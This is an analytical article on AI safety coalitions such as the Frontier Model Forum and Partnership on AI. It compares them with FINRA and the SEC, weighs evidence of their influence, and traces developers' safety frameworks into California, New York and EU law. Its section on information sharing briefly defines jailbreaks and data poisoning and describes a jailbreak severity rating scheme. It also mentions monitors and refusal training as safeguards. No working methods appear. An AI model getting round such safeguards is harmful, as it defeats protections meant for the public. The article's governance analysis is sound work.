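# Coalition bodies for AI safety norms and how far they have shaped cross-industry standards

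## What these coalitions are and how they differ from regulators

Coalition bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) safety norms are standing organisations of companies, public agencies or nonprofits that write shared expectations about how people should build, test, buy and release AI. They have no legal power to impose these expectations. Two organisations share the nickname GovAI. The GovAI Coalition is a network of local, state and federal agencies that the City of San José, California, founded in November 2023 to set common terms for the AI that governments buy and use. The Centre for the Governance of AI is a research institute, not a coalition, and it publishes studies and trains researchers. Allan Dafoe founded it at the University of Oxford in 2018, and it has been an independent nonprofit since 2021.

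Coalitions work in an area where legislatures have been slow to act. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Thomas (2026) gives several reasons why AI is hard to regulate from outside. The technology changes faster than statutes do. Much of the knowledge rule-makers need is proprietary or known only to people who work at the companies. And a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to faster rivals. A shared norm, meaning an expectation that all the competitors accept, could in principle ease these difficulties, because insiders would write it, could revise it quickly, and would all accept the same delays. But if nobody can enforce the norm, companies will still be tempted to undercut it.

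### The main types of body

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a membership organisation for AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues. The FMF's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of safety and security for the most capable models, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Representatives of the member companies make up its operating board. The FMF defines a "frontier" model broadly, as any general-purpose model that outperforms all those that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. Its *Membership* also requires applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release,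 and commit to at least three years of financial support. Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders by June 2025. In April 2026 Thomas counted every major frontier developer as a member except Elon Musk's xAI.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is part of the Linux Foundation and produces security tools and specifications for open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, reuse and change. Companies pay to be members, but *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets anyone take part in the technical work, member or not. Each top-tier member appoints one representative to the Governing Board, and the ordinary members together elect up to three. Contributors elect six of the nine people on the Technical Advisory Council, which approves and organises the technical projects. The council normally meets in public and the board in private.

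The GovAI Coalition organises public agencies that buy AI. It began after San José and other agencies found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and the use of data in their products. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. In March 2024 the coalition published its first templates, including an AI FactSheet on which vendors describe their systems. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology. Public agencies hold the board seats, while academics and civil society groups may co-chair committees, under the terms in the City of San José's *Join the Coalition*. The city council has since voted to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) links the change to the hope of philanthropic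 money.

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies launched in 2016. Its partners include universities, civil society groups and media organisations as well as companies, whereas the FMF's members are all developers. The Partnership's guidance therefore comes from negotiation between people who build AI and people who criticise it.

None of these four can issue a formal standard. Formal standards come from recognised standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose national members adopt documents under fixed voting rules. ISO has no more power than the FMF to compel a company to do anything, but its procedure gives its documents more standing with governments and courts.

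Binding rules begin with the supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes rules for the firms that fund it and is overseen by a public regulator. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered individuals. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes a private membership organisation that has responsibilities under federal law but is "not part of the government". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency whose powers come directly from Congress, supervises FINRA.

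### Coalition, SRO and regulator compared

People in the AI industry and in Washington often talk about the FMF as if it were an early version of FINRA. Thomas does too, and he wants Congress to turn the FMF into a body like FINRA. He says the FMF lacks "statutory authority, mandatory membership, and government oversight". Those gaps account for most of the differences below.

| | Coalition body (FMF) | Supervised SRO (FINRA) | Regulator (SEC) |
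|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Agreement among the members | Federal statute, and registration with the SEC | Federal statute |
| Membership | Optional, with entry criteria | Compulsory for most brokers | None; the law covers everyone within its scope |
| Power to inspect | None in law; members choose what to show | Routine examinations and investigations for cause | Examines firms, and examines FINRA |
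| Sanctions | None in law | Fines, restitution, suspension, expulsion, bars | Can sue and penalise firms, and can reverse FINRA's decisions |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mainly fees from the firms it oversees | A budget that Congress sets |
| Rights of outsiders | No legal right to comment or appeal | Public comment on rules; firms and individuals under sanction may appeal to the SEC, then the courts | Public comment on rules; review by the courts |

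An SRO follows a lot of public procedure to make a rule. At FINRA, staff draft a proposal, estimate its economic effects and take it to advisory committees and then to the board. The board may put the draft out for public comment, usually for one or two months. FINRA then files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it and normally opens a second comment period of 21 days. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings, and with every extension the process can run to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the law treats the rule as approved. Fee changes, interpretations of existing rules and administrative changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can therefore block FINRA's rules, but doing so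 depends on having enough staff and interest to object in time.

Coalitions have no comparable obligations. The FMF can publish a document as soon as its members agree on one, which makes it fast, and it doesn't have to reply to anyone. Some coalitions do give outsiders a say, as OpenSSF does in its open working groups, but under a charter that a simple majority of the board can amend with the Linux Foundation's consent.

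The bodies differ even more in their power to inspect. FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025 and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for cause, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). An applicant to the FMF supplies evidence about its own safety processes, and no statute entitles the Forum to inspect them. Outside evaluators of AI models are in much the same position. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

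When FINRA finds a violation, its enforcement staff file a complaint, and a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry hears the case. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, the losing firm or individual can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Penalties can include a bar from the industry, which FINRA imposed on 187 people in 2025. By contrast, a company that ignores an FMF recommendation risks embarrassment and, at worst, losing its membership.

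The coalition and the SRO are most alike in their funding. Members' fees fund the FMF, and regulatory fees from member firms supplied 60 per cent of FINRA's operating revenue in 2025. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose bonds they rated. To counter this conflict of interest, FINRA gives public governors more seats than industry governors and files every fee change with the SEC. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations doubt that this is enough, since the public members can acquire conflicts of their own. The FMF has no similar safeguard, and its board consists of the companies that fund it.

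An SRO can also exist without a supervisor if firms agree by contract to obey it. The American nuclear industry set one up after the Three Mile Island accident. A planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would likewise start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### From norm to law

A coalition's text can spread well beyond the members who wrote it. Model signing, which means attaching a cryptographic signature to an AI model's files, is a useful example. Suppose developers broadly agree that anyone who downloads a model should be able to tell who released it and whether somebody has altered it since. That agreement is a norm. Even if it is sincere, two companies could both claim to follow it while doing incompatible things.

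A specification removes that freedom by fixing which files to sign, how to compute the signature and what format to store it in, so that one company's software can check a signature made by another's. Coalitions are good at writing specifications, which a small group of engineers can draft in months and change the following year.

A formal standard may contain the same technical content as a coalition's norms, but it is produced differently. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Drafts go through committees and national votes, which is slow, but the result has the assent of countries and firms that had no part in the original coalition. It is still voluntary. The *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023), from the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, states that regulations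 are "bound by law and as such must be applied", while standards rest on consensus.

A voluntary standard becomes a technical regulation only when a regulatory authority refers to it, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*. According to *private standards*, a text on the place of ISO and IEC documents in public policy, a law can name the standard or copy its text word for word. A law can also set a general requirement, such as an adequate level of security, and leave the detail to a standard. The European Union's AI Act takes this last approach. Thomas notes that it hands technical standard-setting to private bodies whose participants come mostly from industry.

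Few texts go through the steps in order. A legislature can take a norm directly from companies' published policies without waiting for ISO, and a specification can spread through an entire industry with no official status beyond being published on a website. The number of steps a document has completed is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters.

A voluntary text can also gain force even if no law mentions it. The simplest way is through a contract. If a hospital's contract requires a software supplier to follow a specification, a court can enforce that promise like any other. Government procurement can have the same effect on a larger scale. A vendor can easily refuse one city that asks for a FactSheet, but when several hundred agencies ask for the same FactSheet, providing it starts to look like a condition of doing business with government. According to GovAI Coalition slides from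 August 2025, members had written AI policies from the coalition's templates and had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which other agencies can use without running their own tender. Private buyers can create the same pressure. FIDH's *ISO* points out that ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, became a market requirement even though it is voluntary everywhere.

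Liability works more indirectly. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a standard that most of the industry follows is evidence of what reasonable care looks like, even against a company that never agreed to it. SB-813, a Californian bill pending in April 2026, would make this link explicit by licensing private organisations to verify AI companies and giving verified companies some protection in court. Thomas doubts that liability can do much about the worst outcomes, because a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage and would know that in advance.

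### Three tests of influence

A coalition has influence if things would have gone differently without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but documents and data can provide evidence about parts of the question.

One test is whether the coalition's text came first. If a law or standard appeared before the coalition's document, the coalition cannot have been its source. Surprisingly many claims can fail this test. Passing it proves little, since both texts may derive from an older one.

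Another is uptake, the use of a coalition's output by people or institutions outside the group that wrote it. When Google follows an FMF recommendation that its own staff helped to draft, the recommendation may only record what Google was already doing. It is better evidence of influence when a city that never attended a meeting copies a GovAI Coalition template into its own policy.

The most demanding test of a norm is whether it changes conduct, and a norm can pass the tests of priority and uptake but fail this one. The FMF's entry criteria require safety reviews that are capable of delaying a release, and OpenAI is a founding member. In Thomas's account, OpenAI nevertheless responded to competition by spending less time on safety testing before release. This broke no FMF rule, as far as the published criteria go, because they require a review process but set no minimum length for it.

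Even a text that passes all three may have succeeded for reasons other than the coalition. To credit a coalition with a standard or a change in conduct, one must show that it would not have come about, or not in that form, without the coalition. This is unusually difficult in AI because the bodies overlap. Google and Microsoft founded the FMF with two other companies, and OpenSSF lists both among its founding members. Large companies like these also send experts to formal standards committees and employ lobbyists. The FMF says it does not lobby, but this does not bind its members when they act in their own names. If a phrase from an FMF paper turns up in a statute, a legislator's aide may have read the paper. Or a member company may already have had the phrase in its own policy and supplied it both to the FMF and, through its lobbyists, to the legislature. The statute would read the same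 in either case, but the coalition would have made a difference only in the first.

Selection is a second problem. A developer must publish guidelines on risk before the FMF will admit it, so members would have more safety policies than non-members even if the Forum had no effect on them. A fair comparison would follow the same companies before and after they joined, and account for other changes in those years, including new laws, public alarm and more powerful models. There are few frontier developers and nearly all of them are members, so there are hardly any non-members to compare them with.

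Some kinds of evidence are more useful for these tests than others. Self-reports and testimony can establish what a coalition produced and what its participants believe it achieved, but these witnesses have an interest in the answer. Comparing the wording of laws with earlier documents can show which came first, and a distinctive shared phrase can make borrowing very likely, though it rarely identifies who passed the phrase on. Figures on technical uptake, such as how many models carry a signature, measure actual use by outsiders. They do not show whether anyone checks the signatures or whether another tool would have worked as well. Committee records, where they are public, can show who submitted a draft and what became of it, but not whether any company applies the finished standard. Procurement records can prove that an agency put a coalition's clause into a contract, which gives the clause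 legal force, but they cannot prove that the vendor complied. Scored audits, in which outsiders grade companies against their own promises, come closest to measuring conduct. However, they depend heavily on what the companies disclose, and the grades do not explain why a company did well or badly. Older industries, such as finance and nuclear power, have decades of history that includes real failures, which can show which arrangements tended to hold up under commercial pressure. How far that history applies to AI depends on whether a handful of very large developers will behave like thousands of brokers or like the operators of dozens of power stations.

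## Self-reports and testimony: the Frontier Model Forum and Partnership on AI

Most of what the public knows about the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI comes from the two bodies' own annual reports, announcements and membership rules. These are good sources on who belongs, who pays and what the members publish, but they offer mostly general claims about whether either body has changed how any company behaves. A former member of the Partnership has disputed that it had this effect, and researchers who studied similar bodies in other industries found little evidence for such claims.

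### Founding, members and money

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five would have a representative on a ten-member board and that the group did not intend to lobby governments. In the founding press release (TelecomTV, *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, 2016), the companies promised to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a co-chair, told Xconomy (*Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*) that the partnership would be "fiercely independent". The founders did not disclose how much money they had pledged.

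Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* now credits the founding to a coalition of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions. In the 2016 announcement, five companies founded the Partnership and planned to invite the other groups later. The early funding also came from industry, through multi-year grants from the five founders and Apple.

The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organisations. The directors approve the overall strategy and every new partner, but they do not decide what individual projects conclude, so a company on the board has no formal way to remove a recommendation. Ordinary partners contribute to the work, but the published rules include no provision for them to vote. Those that are companies also make an annual charitable contribution. Unlike the FMF, the Partnership has 501(c)(3) status,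 the American tax category for charities.

Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives no total in dollars. The report lists about 140 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute, but not Anthropic.

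The FMF's four founders launched it on 26 July 2023 with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. They defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition would have admitted only the leading company at the time, and the FMF later adopted the looser twelve-month definition it uses now. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the six companies were still the only members in May 2026.

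The founders also promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still described this board on its website in the future tense. By September 2026 the Forum had removed it from the description of its governance, which mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the operating board.

That operating board has six people, one from each company, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Four of them have jobs in policy or global affairs, and a fifth is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Neither the annual report nor the membership page explains how the board votes or whether one company can block a publication. The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A budget of that size pays for a small staff, and the FMF says it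 draws on its members' technical expertise.

The Frontier Model Forum has stricter conditions of entry than the Partnership. Besides having the safety guidelines and review processes described earlier, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. It must also show that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations. The Forum's membership page does not mention any later check that members still meet these conditions.

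By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications*. The technical reports mostly explain how to carry out a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The FMF had also sent five comments to American government bodies. Anybody can answer most requests for comment, so the comments are weak evidence that officials take the FMF seriously.

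An invitation to testify is better evidence of access than a self-report. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026 about how frontier models affect critical infrastructure (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Google vice president among the other witnesses. Google, an FMF member, could therefore reach the subcommittee that day through both the FMF and its own executive, which makes it hard to say what the FMF added.

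### The information-sharing agreement

A developer that discovers a weakness in its own model has reasons not to disclose it. Rivals might take advantage, regulators might punish the developer, and someone might sue. Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities are suspicious of rivals who exchange private information. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year with its members' lawyers and technical experts working out what members could safely tell one another. In March 2025 it announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed an agreement.

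To qualify for sharing, a piece of information must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. The usual example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to tamper with it. Members can share who the likely attackers are, how they get in and what traces they leave.
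- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary, so the member that holds the information decides whether to share it. Only other members may receive it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, all limited to safety and security. These include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats and preparing for incidents. If Anthropic told Google about a new jailbreak, Google could test its own models against it and train them to resist it, but could not use the information to make a more attractive product.

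The FMF says it has built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust rules, but it doesn't describe them in detail. In its public accounts, it doesn't mention a penalty for misusing shared information, or anyone outside the membership who checks how companies use it. The narrow scope probably helps with antitrust compliance, because competition authorities worry most about rivals who discuss prices and commercial plans.

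The most specific examples of sharing come from before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the FMF arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about the findings. Later accounts are vaguer. The FMF's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF added that it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

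An outsider can check very little of this. The update does not give details of how many vulnerabilities were shared, which companies reported them, which flaws were fixed or how long the fixes took. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But publishing yearly totals, or the typical delay between a warning and a fix, would inform the public while giving attackers little help. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum went further, claiming that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again gave no example.

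Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) offers some outside support for the basic claim. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three companies were using the FMF to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor harvests the answers of a leading model to build or improve its own. So companies do seem to use the channel. But they were also defending their products against Chinese competitors, and each stood to gain commercially from cooperating. Nobody outside has reported on whether a company would be as forthcoming about an embarrassing flaw that only it knew about.

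The founders originally wanted governments and civil society to share information through the FMF as well. Nearly three years later, the information-sharing agreement still covered only the six members. The FMF planned a trial with other frontier developers and was exploring how to include governments.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

The FMF wrote its May 2026 brief partly to distinguish the agreement from a system of incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and is meant to prevent harm. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority that something has already gone wrong, and the law usually requires it once an event meets a set definition. The brief also distinguishes incident response, the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the developer's own staff.

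Suppose testers at one company find a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models. Nobody has been hurt, so the company may not have to report it, but the other developers would want to know that day. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the company may have a legal duty to notify a regulator, who needs to understand what happened even if the company would rather not explain it. Voluntary sharing among developers cannot meet that need, because the regulator isn't a party to it.

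The FMF recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, allow enough time for analysis and consult those who would have to report. It also warns against rules that would automatically require a company to report any problem it shares with other companies. The reasoning is sensible, since companies would tell competitors less about near misses if doing so meant telling a regulator too, and broad definitions could bury serious cases under trivial ones. But each recommendation would also lighten the obligations of the companies that fund the FMF, which is a reason to read the brief cautiously.

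By late November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had released a document that outsiders can test, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It presents a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is when it unlocks a model's hacking abilities. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Together the scores determine a tier, which should help companies fix the worst problems first. The FMF intends to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December. Executives from five of the six members, all except Meta, praised the framework in the announcement, but none said their company would be bound by the ratings.

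### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF's founders and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, worth about $12 million, in late 2023 to pay for independent research on the risks of advanced models. The philanthropic money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for projects on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million. Meserole puts the total at more than $10 million in his letter in the annual report, which does not itemise the rest.

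The FMF's grants have led to its most visible products. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with text and images to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models give useful help with bacterial weapons, and was waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Researchers with no connection to the FMF can use the virology test and judge its quality, which they can't do with the shared jailbreaks. It is harder to know whether SecureBio would have found the money elsewhere.

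The fund has become less independent of the companies over time. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the FMF took over and awarded the second round of grants itself. The FMF, whose board consists of six developers, now chooses which researchers to fund to study the risks of those developers' models. The annual report gives no sign that this has influenced a grant, but applicants will know that the developers sit on the board.

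### What the Partnership has produced

The Partnership on AI covers more subjects than the FMF. Its 2025 publications dealt with the most capable models, workers, discrimination, the use of AI inside large companies, and the disclosure of risks to investors and others. Its best-documented work concerns synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered with AI. The Partnership wrote a framework of responsible practices for creating and distributing such material, then asked organisations that support it to describe how they had handled real cases. Eighteen have done so. Google, the nonprofit Meedan and the African civic technology network Code for Africa supplied the last round of cases.

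These case studies are better evidence than a count of signatures because they describe what problem an organisation faced and what it decided. But each organisation wrote about itself, and companies with bad experiences had no obligation to report them. It is also hard to tell from a case study whether the company would have chosen differently without the framework. Google, for instance, has its own staff and commercial reasons for working on labelling AI-generated images.

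The Partnership has also worked on the deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Its progress report examines how providers document the effects of their models after release and what they find difficult about it. The Partnership on AI says that the American standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited this progress report in one of its own. This is modest uptake, since an agency may cite a document without adopting any of its advice. The annual report also has an item on the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, headed "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice". The entry records only that the European authorities approved the code, and does not identify a passage that the Partnership changed.

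The Partnership on AI seems to recognise that it needs better evidence about conduct across the field. It plans an online Progress Hub to track what organisations do after making commitments at international summits and elsewhere. It also plans to assess progress each year. The public is due to get access to the hub in spring 2027. The early contributions came from the Partnership's own partners, and some partners are helping to pay for the project, so its value will depend on whether it publishes unflattering results about them.

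### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, left the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had joined hoping to affect how companies behaved, but it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also said the Partnership had not encouraged the companies to consult civil society systematically.

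The letter's second complaint has less to do with influence. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible. The Partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, and was unlikely to take one because its members included both vendors and opponents of the technology. An organisation that wants a ban will find guidance on responsible use disappointing even if companies follow it. Access Now had also been sceptical from the start, writing when it joined that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards behind them. Its account of the companies may still be right, but it came from an organisation with firm views and only a year's experience of the Partnership.

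Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director at the time, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020). She said that changing industry practice takes a long time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that some corporate members had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement. Her example was that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge overseen by the Partnership. She also thought that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful.

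Lyons's best example shows that two companies took part in an activity the Partnership ran, but not that they changed a product or a policy. Her stronger claim may well be true, but nobody could test it without names, and VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. During the mass protests of June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft did announce that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. The Partnership had no position on the technology, so it would be difficult to credit it with the change.

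In 2020 the Partnership's members also included Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. None of the three is in the 2025 annual report's partner list, and the report doesn't explain why. They may have left in protest, lost interest or lacked the staff to attend. Other rights groups, such as Article 19 and WITNESS, are still partners. The members quoted in the Partnership's annual report and the FMF's announcements are all complimentary, which is to be expected because the two bodies chose which statements to print.

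### Evidence from other multi-stakeholder initiatives

Access Now's experience resembles that of civil society groups in much older multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and outside groups, sometimes with governments, jointly set standards for companies. Well-known ones certify timber, coffee and palm oil. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assessed 40 such initiatives that set international standards affecting human rights. The research began at Harvard Law School in 2010. Over the next decade, the researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, and observed initiatives' meetings.

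They concluded that the initiatives had failed to hold companies to account or to protect people from abuse. Nearly all had civil society representatives on their governing bodies, but of those that disclosed who sat on these bodies, only 13 per cent included people from the affected populations. Reforms generally needed the support of the companies, which had more money and staff for long negotiations. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 published the names of those they had suspended or expelled.

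The researchers also looked at how the 20 oldest initiatives demonstrated their success. Most either claimed broad benefits without sharing evidence or had no public information about their effects. In the previous five years, only five had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect. Many instead cited measures of their growth, such as the number of factories inspected or countries covered.

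The study is less conclusive about AI than its title might suggest. Only one of the 40 initiatives, the Global Network Initiative, was specific to technology, and neither the Partnership nor the FMF was in the sample. Much of the evidence concerns written procedures, and the researchers did not compare member companies with similar non-members. They relied largely on other researchers' reviews for effects on people, and those reviews found benefits that were small, mixed or limited to particular places. MSI Integrity also had its own cause by 2020, having decided to campaign for companies owned and governed by workers and communities.

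The comparison is still discouraging for the AI bodies, because the initiatives in the study all had some way to check on their members, such as audits, reporting or a complaints procedure, and could still seldom show that they had changed much. The FMF and the Partnership publish no comparable procedure for checking whether members follow their guidance. MSI Integrity did find that multi-stakeholder initiatives could be good places to learn, experiment and build trust, and thought they might help to create norms. The two AI bodies can document something close to this. Their records and their members' statements show that they publish guidance, fund research, bring competitors together and present their views to officials, but seldom that anyone acted differently as a result. To show an effect, the FMF would need to give at least one dated case in which a warning from one member led another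 to fix a model, and the Partnership would need to name a company and the practice it changed.

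## Tracing the wording: from developers' safety frameworks to law

Laws are easier to trace than annual reports because legislatures publish their drafts and dates. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted texts built around the frontier safety framework, a document that AI companies had been writing voluntarily since 2023. Lawmakers clearly took the idea from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) contribution is harder to identify because individual companies, an outside evaluator and several governments wrote about frameworks before the FMF did.

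### How a framework works

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and describes a threshold, the level at which a model would be too dangerous to release without extra protection. Tests estimate how close a new model is to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must put specified safeguards in place, which may limit what users can get from the model or protect its files against theft. Named people in the company then decide whether the test results and safeguards justify a release. Companies can agree on these steps even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive.

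The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. The higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

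Asking novices to make a weapon would be unethical, so the tests use substitutes. OpenAI asks its models about planning an attack and about laboratory procedures. Some questions, on troubleshooting experiments with viruses, come from SecureBio, whose virology test the FMF's AI Safety Fund supported. Specialists then judge the results as a whole. A high score on written questions does not prove that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, and a low score may only mean the testers failed to draw out what the model knows.

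In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it rated the system High under its safety framework. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors over conversations about biology, and reserved the right to ban users. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI writes the threshold, picks the tests and makes the decision. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as it says so publicly.

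### The order of publication

The dates for the FMF below come from the Frontier Model Forum's own list of publications.

- July 2023: seven companies, including all four founders of the FMF, promised the White House that they would test models internally and externally before release. The FMF launched five days later.
- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. A week later ARC Evals, the nonprofit evaluator now called METR, described what such a policy should contain and urged other developers to write one.
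- October 2023: the British government included "responsible capability scaling" in guidance for its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.
- December 2023: OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published a framework. A few days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- November 2024: the FMF published *Components of Safety Frameworks*, its first brief on the subject. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared six days later.
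- April to August 2025: the FMF published four technical reports, on assessing capabilities, on risks and thresholds, on mitigations and on third-party assessments.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and a group of experts appointed by California's governor published its final report.
- July 2025: the EU's experts finished the Code.
- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
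- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments with the legislature.

The Seoul commitments turned a format that three companies had adopted into an international expectation. The signatories included companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds it had chosen itself. The commitments contained no penalty for missing the publication deadline.

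### Comparing the clauses

The later texts differ in legal force. The AI Act sets binding duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign the EU Code and use it to show that they meet those duties, but those that refuse must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta, an FMF member, refused in 2025, while xAI, a non-member, signed the chapter on safety and security.

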